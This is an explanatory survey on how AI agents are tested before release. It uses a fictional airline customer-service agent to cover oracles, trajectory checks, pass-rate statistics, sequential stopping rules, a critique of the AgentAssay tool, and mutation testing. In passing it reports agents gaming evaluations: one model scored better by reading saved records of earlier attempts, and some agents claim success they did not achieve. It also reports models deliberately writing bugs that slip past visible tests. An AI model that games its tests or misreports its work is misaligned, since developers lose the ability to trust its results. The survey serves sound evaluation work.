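# Automated generation and scheduling of tests for AI agents before release

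## What a test of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Given instructions and a task, it chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, refund orders and change bookings. Before releasing a new agent or a new version, they test it in roughly the way engineers have long tested ordinary programs. They put it into a known situation, give it something to do, and decide whether what it did was acceptable. Doing this by hand is slow, so developers have begun to use language models to write the tests and software to choose which tests to run, in what order and how often.

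Suppose an airline's customer-service agent can look up and change reservations. Alice opens a chat and asks for an extra checked bag on a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and tells Alice it's done.

Alice, Bob and most of the set-up below come from *AgenTest*, by Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026). The fictional airline comes from *τ-bench*, a public test bed for agents that talk to customers, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). It has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A written policy says that before the agent changes a booking, it must get the customer's user id and the reservation id, list the details of the change, and wait for an explicit yes. Customers may add bags but not remove them. The policy does not require the person asking to be the person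 who holds the booking.

### One test, from set-up to reset

A test case consists of a starting situation, a task or user for the agent to deal with, and a rule for deciding whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. One execution of a test case is called a run.

The run begins when a program loads a fresh copy of the database and looks for a suitable reservation held by someone other than Alice. If it finds none, it edits an existing record to fit. The reservation has to be one to which Bob himself could add a bag. If the test used a reservation number that does not exist, for example, the agent would turn Alice away for that reason, and the run would look like a success without having tested anything.

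A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer, Alice. Its instructions contain her user id, Bob's reservation number and her goal, but none of Bob's private details. By default it cooperates: it makes the request, supplies the facts it has when asked, agrees when asked to confirm, prompts the agent once if the conversation stalls, and stops once the agent has done the job or refused. It cannot see the agent's tool calls, and the agent cannot see the simulated user's instructions.

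The two then talk. The agent might ask for the user id and reservation number, look up the reservation, describe the extra bag and its price, get Alice's agreement, and call the tool that updates baggage. The test checks whether the agent notices the mismatch, which it can do because the reservation record contains the user id of the person who booked.

During the run, the test program saves every message, every tool call with its arguments, every tool result, and every change to the database. This record is the trajectory, which other authors call a trace or a transcript.

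After the conversation ends, the oracle decides whether the run passed. An oracle can be a program, a person or a model. A short program is enough for Alice's request, since it only has to compare the user id of the person asking with the user id on the reservation that the agent changed. If the question were whether Alice had clearly agreed to the price, the oracle would have to read the conversation. Developers often use another language model for this, called a judge.

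Last, the program discards the altered database and restores the original. Otherwise, the next run would start with Bob's extra bag already in place. Leftovers can also help an agent unfairly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, mentions a model that did better on some tasks by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from before the era of language models, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response, and it counts the reset as a stimulus.

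### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a small conventional program, a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function should return false, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. This test assumes that the same input always produces the same output, that there is one right answer, and that only the answer matters. None of these assumptions holds for the airline agent, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists all three problems among the obstacles to testing agents.

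**The same input can give different runs.** A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory its output should never vary. In commercial services it still varies, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to the system that runs the model, including the limited precision of its arithmetic, the division of work among processors, and the grouping of requests into batches. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which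 one the model picks.

Random variation in a model's output might change one word of a single answer, but it can change an agent's whole run, because the model reads the earlier tokens and tool results before it chooses the next token. Suppose the agent starts one run by looking up the reservation and another by asking Alice for her id. The model then reads different text in each run, and the runs may end differently. The simulated user is also a language model, so it adds variation of its own.

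So a developer repeats the test and reports a pass rate, the share of runs that the oracle accepts. If the agent protects Bob's booking in nine conversations out of ten, a single run will probably pass, and the developer will miss the failure.

**Several behaviours can be correct.** The agent could tell Alice that it can only change her own bookings, or suggest that Bob get in touch himself. It could word either reply in many ways, and a test that compared the reply with a stored sentence would reject nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues avoid this by comparing databases instead of replies. They write each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one final state, however the conversation goes, which in Alice's case is an unchanged reservation.

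A test's instructions and expected result need careful writing. If the instructions for a simulated user omit the preferred payment method, for example, the user may name a different one in each run, and the final databases will differ even though the agent did nothing wrong. Test authors also overlook good answers. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get a customer a better result than the test's author had thought possible, but the test marked the run as a failure.

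**A test needs a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.** Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this for a given input the test oracle problem. It is easy for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of work. To avoid that work, a language model can read the documentation and write the checks, or it can judge the behaviour itself. Mughal and Bilal ask what one would point to in defending the verdict from either method.

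If the agent breaks the rule about explicit confirmation, a judge with the airline's policy can quote that rule, but the policy has no sentence saying that Alice may not change Bob's booking. Almost anyone would agree that she may not, but that rule rests on general knowledge of how reservations work, either a person's or what the model learned in training. This is a problem when an unwritten rule is less obvious, because an engineer who disputes the verdict has no document to check it against. It would be better to ask the airline and write the answer down.

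### Faults in the outcome and faults on the way

An outcome check looks at the state of the environment after the run has ended. Its great advantage is that an agent cannot pass merely by claiming success. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking.

A fault may not be visible in the outcome, though. After Alice's chat, the database shows an extra bag on Bob's reservation and a charge to Bob's card, as it would if Bob had asked for the bag himself. Checking that the data are valid, or that the agent completed the request, would not reveal the fault. Comparing the database with an expected one would, but only if the test's author foresaw that someone might ask to change a stranger's booking and recorded "no change" as the right result.

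Even a well-prepared comparison of final databases misses some faults. If Bob asks for the bag himself and the agent adds it without waiting for his confirmation, the agent has broken the policy, but the final database is identical to that of a faultless run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scoring. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the agent reaches the right end state by violating the procedure.

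Finding these faults requires a trajectory check, which examines the steps the agent took. Cao and colleagues compare the agent's actions with what the policy allows, its statements to the customer about the policy with the policy's text, the actions it claimed with its tool calls, and the facts it reported with the data it retrieved. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a more minor example, an agent that writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same turn. The airline's policy forbids this, but the violation may not change the database.

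Test beds mix the two approaches. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to Yao and colleagues' test bed, let the author of a task choose among five kinds of check. Applied to the airline they might look like this:

| Check | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | The whole final database | Does it match the expected one? |
| Status assertion | One condition on the final state | Does Bob's reservation still have one bag? |
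| Communicated information | The agent's messages | Did the agent state the price of the bag? |
| Action matching | Tool calls in the trajectory | Did the agent look up the reservation? |
| Natural-language assertion | The conversation | Did the agent explain its refusal? |

Developers disagree about how strictly a test should check the steps an agent takes. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't anticipate, and it generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman, two Google engineers writing about coding agents, check for particular tool calls when a task has one best solution and use looser checks when it has many. These positions are closer than they sound, because a test can require a few steps without prescribing the rest.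 A script of ten tool calls mostly enforces the test author's habits, but a test can enforce the airline's own rule that the agent must get confirmation before changing a booking, and leave the agent free to do everything else in any order.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every run it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts every acceptable run. In general, no oracle is both. A database comparison is unsound if it passes the run in which the agent added a bag without Bob's consent, and the comparison that failed Opus 4.5 for using a loophole was incomplete.

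### From test cases to a decision

The work falls into three jobs, the first of which is writing the test cases. A person or a model can do this, drawing on sources such as the policy, the tool definitions, customer complaints and records of past failures. A good suite includes cases in which the agent should act and cases in which it should not. An agent that refuses every request for a bag would pass Alice's test, and only a test in which Bob asks on his own behalf would reveal the problem. When one model writes both the scenario and the oracle, it can misread the policy the same way in both, and the test will then pass an agent that makes the same mistake.

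Every run requires model calls for the agent, for the simulated user and often for a judge. Running fifty test cases ten times each produces five hundred conversations, and a team may want to repeat them after every change. Scheduling the suite therefore means deciding which cases to run, in what order, how often to repeat each, and when to stop. The team can do many runs at once if each has its own copy of the database.

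A test run can fail because the agent erred, but also because the simulated user strayed from its role, the oracle was wrong, or a tool crashed. Anthropic advises reading the trajectories, and treats a case that a strong model never passes as a likely sign of a broken test. Teams also commonly check for regressions, in which the agent's behaviour gets worse after a change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the surrounding code. For example, the airline might shorten its agent's instructions to save money and find that the agent no longer compares user ids. To detect regressions, teams keep suites of tasks that the agent already handles well, so that any drop in performance is easy to see.

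A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses the test results to decide whether to release the agent, block it, or test it further. The airline could release a new version if it protects other people's bookings in at least 98 of 100 runs, block it below 90, and run more tests in between. These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones is hard. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of a single failed run, which may have failed by chance, and watch pass rates over many runs instead. Fixing the rule in advance also prevents a team with a deadline from explaining away a disappointing result.

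### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A team can use statistical theory to calculate how many runs it needs to distinguish a pass rate of 98% from one of 95%. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble the agent's future work, but it cannot show whether those assumptions hold for the team's own suite.

Controlled experiments compare methods under the same conditions. Researchers plant faults in a program or an agent and count how many each method detects, or they give several methods the same agent and compare what they find. These experiments can show that one method beats another on that test bed, but they don't show how well the planted faults represent those that real customers would meet. The test bed can also be simpler than the real setting, as when a fictional airline with 2,000 reservations is used in place of a real one.

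A more direct approach is to forecast from tests how often a model will misbehave, release it, and count how often it does. Only this kind of study measures what a release gate is supposed to predict. However, few organisations have the conversations needed to do it, and rare misbehaviour may not occur often enough to count. Live traffic also comes without correct answers to check against, so counting misbehaviour after release depends on an oracle, as testing does.

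Surveys and case reports describe what teams do, what they worry about and what has gone wrong. They are the best source on actual practice and can reveal problems that no experimenter thought to include. They are poor evidence of cause and effect, since a company that tests heavily may have a reliable agent for other reasons.

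## Statistical theory: how many runs a release decision needs

Suppose the airline runs Alice's test 100 times and the agent leaves Bob's booking alone in 98 of the runs, for an observed pass rate of 98%. The airline wants to know the true pass rate, which is the share of runs the agent would pass if the test were repeated forever. A range of true rates is compatible with 98 passes in 100. Statistical methods that predate language models can be used to calculate how wide that range is and how many runs it takes to narrow it. The basic formulas assume that every run has the same chance of passing and that no run affects another, like tosses of a biased coin.

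### From a count of passes to a range

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The simplest version is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve, so it can be badly wrong for small samples. If an agent passes all 20 of its runs, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 passes don't prove that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a tool-use test with only 20 questions.

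The Wilson interval, from 1927, behaves much better. It consists of every true rate p that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 passes in 20 runs, the interval is 84% to 100%. For 98 passes in 100 runs, it is 93.0% to 99.4%. The airline's hypothetical gate releases a version at 98 passes in 100, so it could release an agent that fails one time in twenty.

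If none of n runs fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. An agent that fails at rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of n clean runs in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

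### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that passes 90% of the time may still be unreliable at a job it has to do repeatedly. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing eight in a row is 0.9 to the 8th power, or 0.43, while its chance of passing at least once in eight tries is almost exactly 1. Researchers write the probability of passing all k tries as pass^k and the probability of passing at least one of them as pass@k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with their airline test bed.

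The right measure depends on the consequences of a failure. A coding agent can try five times and keep an attempt that works, provided a reliable check can identify it, but an agent that has charged Bob's card can't discard the attempt. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network, a single success in many tries may be enough to matter, so pass@k is the cautious choice.

The average pass rate is enough to calculate both measures only if all the tasks are equally hard. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single try. If every problem had a 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and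 others hardly ever, so retrying helped less than the calculation predicts, and consistent success was far more common.

The remedy is to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k of its runs that contain no failure. With nine passes in ten runs and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible groups exclude the one failure, so the estimate is one half.

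### Comparing an old version with a new one

Most release decisions concern a change. The airline has shortened the agent's instructions and wants to know whether the new version is worse. It could raise a false alarm about a version that is just as good as the old one, or it could miss a real regression. The probability of catching a regression of a given size is the test's power. A team has to choose the size of regression it wants to catch, the false-alarm rate and the power before it can calculate how many runs it needs.

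Say the old version passes 90% of the time, and the airline wants to catch a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 90% power. With n runs of each version, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the airline raises the alarm only if the observed drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To catch a true ten-point drop nine times in ten, it needs those ten points to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold. Ten points must therefore equal 2.927 standard errors, which gives

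n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

That is 214 runs of each version, or 428 in all, for a single test case. The 5% is one-sided because the airline is looking only for a fall.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, which describes an open-source tool of that name for regression-testing agents, puts the requirement at about 100 runs for the same drop and the same error rates. A figure of that size is correct for a different question. If the airline compares the new version with a fixed standard of 90%, only one of the two rates carries random error, and the requirement falls to about 101 runs. That would suit an airline that has promised its customers 90%, or that has measured the old version over many thousands of runs. It is too few for comparing two versions that the team has to measure afresh. Small differences cost far more in either case:

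| Fall to detect | Runs of the new version, against a fixed rate | Runs of each version, when comparing two |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 |
| 98% to 95% | 289 | 639 |
| 99% to 98% | 1,177 | 2,526 |

The formula Bhardwaj prints for the figure of 100 differs from both of these because it includes the extra variance of a two-version comparison and uses a two-sided alarm. At a 90% pass rate, it gives 190 runs. A worked example later in the paper gives 109, which a one-sample formula produces if one computes the spread at 85%, midway between the two rates.

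The tool's rule for declaring a regression has a more serious problem. Besides statistical significance, Bhardwaj requires the observed drop to be at least as large as the drop the team wants to catch, so that the tool ignores differences too small to matter. But if the team wants to catch a ten-point drop and the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be below ten about half the time. The rule therefore misses about half of such regressions, however many runs the team does, although Bhardwaj derives a miss rate of one in ten. A team could fix this by setting the required drop well below the one it wants to catch.

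Noise in coding benchmark scores is easily mistaken for progress. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two sets of surrounding code and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. When they repeated sweeps of all 500 problems with nothing changed, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine sweeps per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

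### Giving both versions the same tests

The calculation above ignores which test each run came from. If both versions take the same tests, the team can look only at the tests on which they disagree, using a method that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the change made no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to be "old passed, new failed" or the reverse. Five disagreements then have a 6.3% chance of all going the same way, whichever way that is, and six have a 3.1% chance. A two-sided statistical test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six disagreements to show a significant difference.

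This limits how small an effect a small suite can detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies the calculation to its own comparison of 60 tasks, which could not detect an effect smaller than six tasks, or ten percentage points.

How many runs pairing saves depends on why runs fail, and real agents lie between two extremes. At one extreme, each test has a fixed outcome for each version, and the new version fails a tenth of the tests, all of which the old one passed. The airline is testing only for a drop in the pass rate, so five disagreements are enough to show one, and running 78 tests once per version has a 90% chance of catching the regression. At the other extreme, every test has the same 90% chance of passing under the old version and the same 80% chance under the new. Pairing runs by test then doesn't help, and the airline again needs about 214 runs per version.

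Whether to spend money on more tests or more repeats depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between tests and how much from differences between runs. Let B be the variance in true pass rate between tests, and W the average variance between runs of the same test. With m tests and r runs of each, the variance of the overall pass rate is B/m + W/(m × r), so more repeats reduce only the second term.

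If an agent's true pass rate averages 90% across tests, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, running a hundred different tests once each gives a standard error of 3 points. Running ten tests ten times each also takes a hundred runs, but the standard error is 6.7 points, and even unlimited repeats of those ten tests would only reduce it to 6.3. These standard errors apply if the airline wants to generalise to requests outside the suite. If it cares only about those ten tests, repeating them is enough.

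*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of models that rewrite the code around them, shows that repeated runs may do little to make smaller changes detectable. With 27 independent series of rewrites, the smallest average change it could detect was about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeats would lower that only to 5.9 points under one assumption about run-to-run noise, but to 2.1 under another. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a calculation by Evan Miller of Anthropic in which more responses per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

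### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

A fixed plan of 100 runs wastes money if the new version fails nine of its first ten. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method for checking the evidence after every observation. An early use was factory quality control, where inspecting an item also costs money.

For the airline, let 90% be the acceptable pass rate and 80% the unacceptable one. After each run, the team divides the probability of the results so far if the true pass rate were 80% by their probability if it were 90%. A high ratio is evidence of a regression. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

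Wald's limits follow from the error rates. Every sequence of results that ends with the ratio at or above the upper limit U is at least U times as probable at an 80% pass rate as at 90%, so the same is true of all such sequences together. The airline wants to reach the upper limit with probability 0.90 if the rate is 80% and 0.05 if it is 90%, so it sets U to 0.90/0.05 = 18. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The ratio usually goes slightly past a limit instead of landing on it, so the actual error rates differ a little from the planned ones.

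Five straight failures bring the ratio to 32, and the airline rejects the new version. Four bring it only to 16, which is not enough to reject. Accepting the version takes at least 20 straight passes, which bring the ratio below 0.105, and each failure along the way adds about six to the number of passes needed. The test ends after about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 101 for the fixed plan. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34 runs for these two rates, but the formula in the same paper gives about 54 for the second as well. If the true rate is near 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs. An individual test can take much longer, so teams cap the number of runs.

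Twenty straight passes do not establish that the agent passes 90% of the time, because the Wilson interval for that result extends down to 84%. Wald's test shows only that a 90% pass rate explains the result better than an 80% pass rate.

A team cannot safely save runs by checking an ordinary fixed-size test as results come in and stopping at the first significant one, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is bound to come eventually. Stopping at the first good result can also favour release. An agent whose true pass rate is 95% has a 12% chance of passing at least 98 runs in 100. If the team repeats the 100 runs up to five times and accepts the first good result, that chance rises to 47%.

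Newer methods let testers check the results at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, explains these methods through betting. A gambler bets against a claim, such as "this agent passes 90% of the time", in a game that is fair if the claim is true. If it is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. A large total is therefore evidence against the claim, and the total is called an e-value. Wald's ratio is the gambler's total in one such game. It doubles after a failure and shrinks to 8/9 of its value after a pass, so at a 90% pass rate the average multiplier is exactly 1.

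This approach remains valid even when an auditor chooses each new test based on earlier results, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops it for that purpose. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to programs that repeatedly propose edits to themselves. The method compares a batch of edited candidates with the current version on the same tasks, in random order, and either accepts a named candidate, concludes that none is better, or remains undecided. In six recorded loops in which a model rewrote its own instructions, the method settled every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, and its answers always matched what the full table of scores would have shown. The guarantee does not extend to tasks outside the table.

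Sometimes the goal is an accurate estimate of the pass rate rather than a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that stops testing when the range of plausible pass rates is narrow enough, for instance five percentage points wide. In nine trial settings with 2,000 planned runs or slightly fewer, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the final score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests must come in random order, because several easy questions at the start could otherwise end testing too soon.

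Any stopping rule of this kind can stop too early when the event is rare. If a model succeeds at something harmful in one try out of 200, its estimated rate will very quickly appear to have settled at zero. Pilditch therefore multiplies the measured width by five whenever the estimated rate is below 1%, which delays stopping. The nine settings did not trigger this safeguard, because their lowest rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately. The settings also used question answering and writing tasks, where runs are much shorter than an agent's.

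### Fifty tests at once

A suite contains many tests, and each one can raise a false alarm. If the airline checks 50 tests for a regression at the 5% level, and the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, provided the tests are independent. The average number of false alarms is 2.5. A team that blocks a release on any alarm will block nearly every release, and will probably soon learn to ignore the alarms.

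The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests each must meet a level of 0.1%. It works whether or not the tests are independent. Bhardwaj uses Holm's refinement, which holds only the strongest result to 0.1%, the next to 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its level. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% at the 0.1% level takes about 478 runs of each version instead of 214, or nearly 48,000 conversations for all 50 tests.

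Few teams will pay for that many runs. They can instead pool the routine tests into one overall pass rate, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and judge separately the few failures that would block a release on their own, such as charging a stranger's card. But pooling can hide a serious problem, because if one of 50 tests goes from always passing to always failing, the overall rate drops by only two percentage points. Running a well-chosen subset of the suite also cuts the cost, but it may miss failures that the full suite would catch.

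### AgentAssay's verdicts and its experiment

Bhardwaj's tool combines several of these ideas. Its basic verdict compares the Wilson interval for the pass rate with a required rate. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. If the required rate is 85% and 90% of runs pass, 50 runs give an interval of 79% to 96% and 100 runs give 83% to 94%, so both verdicts are inconclusive. With 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the verdict is pass. A release gate built on this verdict deploys the agent on a pass, blocks it on a fail, and sends inconclusive results to a person.

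A third verdict is better than forcing every result into pass or fail, but it can leave a lot of work for the person who reviews the unclear results. A suite passes only if every test passes. If a good agent has a 90% chance of a clear pass on each of 50 independent tests, it has about a 0.5% chance of clearly passing them all.

To reduce the number of runs, Bhardwaj also summarises each trajectory as a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which cover such things as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A standard test, Hotelling's T², then measures the distance between the average fingerprints of two versions, relative to how much fingerprints normally vary from run to run. The 14 numbers carry more information than a single pass or fail, so they can reveal a change in fewer runs.

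A fingerprint test can flag a change that isn't for the worse. An airline that shortens its agent's instructions expects shorter or different conversations, and the test may well flag the new version even if it handles every booking correctly. Detecting a regression that matters for release requires an oracle, a way to judge whether the agent behaved correctly.

The tool also sets an adaptive budget by making about ten trial runs, measuring how much the fingerprints vary, and planning fewer runs for a steadier agent. The formula gives five runs for a stable agent, which Bhardwaj raises to 15 to 25 in practice. But an agent that behaves steadily in the trial runs can still have a significant failure rate, since one that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of showing no failure in ten runs.

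The experiment covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 runs at a total cost of $227. The main comparison pitted a fixed 100 runs against the cheaper methods, on four of the models:

| Method | Average runs | Saving in cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
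| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| The same with adaptive budget | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using old recordings | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The 78% saving is real, but it comes from the best possible case. Every model passed every run in every scenario, so the sequential test went straight to its lower limit and stopped after 22 runs each time. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, Wald's formula predicts a saving of a little under half.

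The 100% pass rate throughout also changes what the detection column means. The pass/fail methods correctly reported no fall in the pass rate, so their 0% is not a defect. The fingerprints detected differences in length, response pattern and number of steps. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately injected regressions are still in preparation. Until someone runs them, the 86% does not measure fault detection, and it is hard to say how many of the detections were false alarms. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 79% in one place where the table has 86%, and 98% where the table has 94%.

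The full system saves 100% of runs because it reaches its verdict from recordings of earlier ones. If the airline writes a new check for missing confirmations, it can apply that check to last month's conversations without running the agent again, and every violation it finds is real. But a recording of the old agent, with its long instructions, cannot show whether the agent with the short instructions still compares user ids. Under Bhardwaj's own theorem on reusing recordings, comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one, and only the old version's runs can come from storage. Reusing those would cut the airline's 428 runs to 214, provided the tests, the simulated user and the oracle have stayed the same.

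### What the formulas take as given

All these calculations apply only to the conditions the team tested. If the airline runs Alice's test 300 times without a failure, it has good evidence that the agent can handle her request as the simulated user words it, but has learned very little about how it handles angry customers or customers who write in Portuguese. To draw conclusions about all its customers, the airline would have to sample its test cases from real conversations in the proportions in which they occur. Even then, the runs may not be independent. Bhardwaj notes that some providers reuse stored responses for identical requests, in which case 300 runs could amount to one, and that a provider may update the model partway through a test.

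The formulas also assume that the oracle's verdicts are correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 2%, not 1%. Correcting for this requires a separate study to measure how often the oracle is wrong.

No formula determines what failure rate is acceptable. An airline with 50,000 chats a week and a 1% failure rate will have about 500 bad chats a week. That may be fine if the failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a charge to a stranger's card. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one chat in 10,000 ends in such a charge would take about 30,000 runs without one. It may be easier to change the baggage tool so that it refuses any request in which the two user ids differ.

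## Experiments that check generated tests against known faults

The formulas in the last section assume that the tests detect faults. Researchers check this by running tests on software with a known fault, either a real bug from a project's history or one they planted. Most of this work concerns ordinary programs rather than agents.

### How a model writes tests for a program

Many of the tests a model writes don't run at first, so tools have the model revise them in a loop. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool for Java. The tool sends the model the code of one function, with some of the surrounding code, and asks for tests. It then compiles and runs each test. If a test crashes or doesn't compile, the tool tries six fixed repairs, such as adding a missing semicolon. If those don't work, it returns the test to the model with the error message, up to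 ten times, and discards the test if it still fails.

TestGen-LLM, an earlier system from Meta, applied a stricter filter. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), the system accepted a test only if it compiled, passed reliably and increased coverage, and most of the model's candidates failed at least one condition. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches (the possible outcomes of its decisions) that the tests execute.

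A filter that keeps only passing tests also throws away tests that fail because the program is wrong. The remaining tests can catch a later change that breaks something, but they can't reveal a bug that is already there.

A test can execute every line of a program, and so reach full line coverage, without checking any of the results. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 test suites with ten model configurations and four prompts. Among the suites that ran, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of configuration and prompt, so it was not useful for distinguishing good suites from bad ones. The configurations differed much more in how often their suites ran.

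### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests detect faults. A tool creates many mutants, which are copies of a program with one small fault each, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If no test kills a mutant, it survives, and the developer has found a gap in the tests. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

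Take the leap-year function again, which accepts years divisible by 4 but not by 100, and years divisible by 400. Suppose a model writes two tests, one expecting "true" for 2024 and the other "false" for 2023. If the function is a single line of code, these tests already cover all of it. Here is what happens with four mutants:

| Change to the rule | Tests for 2024 and 2023 | With 1900 and 2000 added |
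|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 5 | Killed | Killed |
| The exception for centuries disappears | Survives | Killed by 1900 |
| 400 becomes 800 | Survives | Killed by 2000 |
| 100 becomes 25 | Survives | Survives |

No test can kill the last mutant, because the altered rule gives the same answers as the original. A year divisible by both 4 and 25 is always divisible by 100. Equivalent mutants like this one shouldn't count against the tests, but no program can recognise all of them. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5 to 20% of generated mutants are equivalent.

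A second system from Meta, called ACH, generated mutants that represented particular kinds of fault and then generated tests to kill them. Al-Ahmad and colleagues report that Meta applied it to 10,795 classes, or units of code, in the language Kotlin. Chang and colleagues had two models compete over several rounds, with one writing mutants that the current tests miss and the other writing tests to kill them. On real bugs from the history of Java projects, their method raised the detection rate by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models, and by 50.2% over EvoSuite, an established tool that uses no language model.

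The contest works because a model that can see the tests is good at evading them. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a small Python program with its tests and asked for a bug that the tests would miss. They confirmed each bug with a much larger hidden test suite. On one set of problems, 87.7% of attempts produced a real bug that the visible tests missed. The figure was 12.2% when the models could not see the tests, and 4.4% for a tool that changes code by fixed rules. The same tests can therefore get a high or a low mutation score depending on how the mutants are made.

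### Tests written from a requirement

A developer may want tests before the code exists, so that they check what the program should do rather than what it happens to do. For this purpose, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, built Req2Test-Bench, a test bed of 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with the test that the project's developers wrote for it. The requirements follow a given-when-then pattern. An airline's might read, "Given a booking with one bag, when the customer adds another, then the booking shows two bags."

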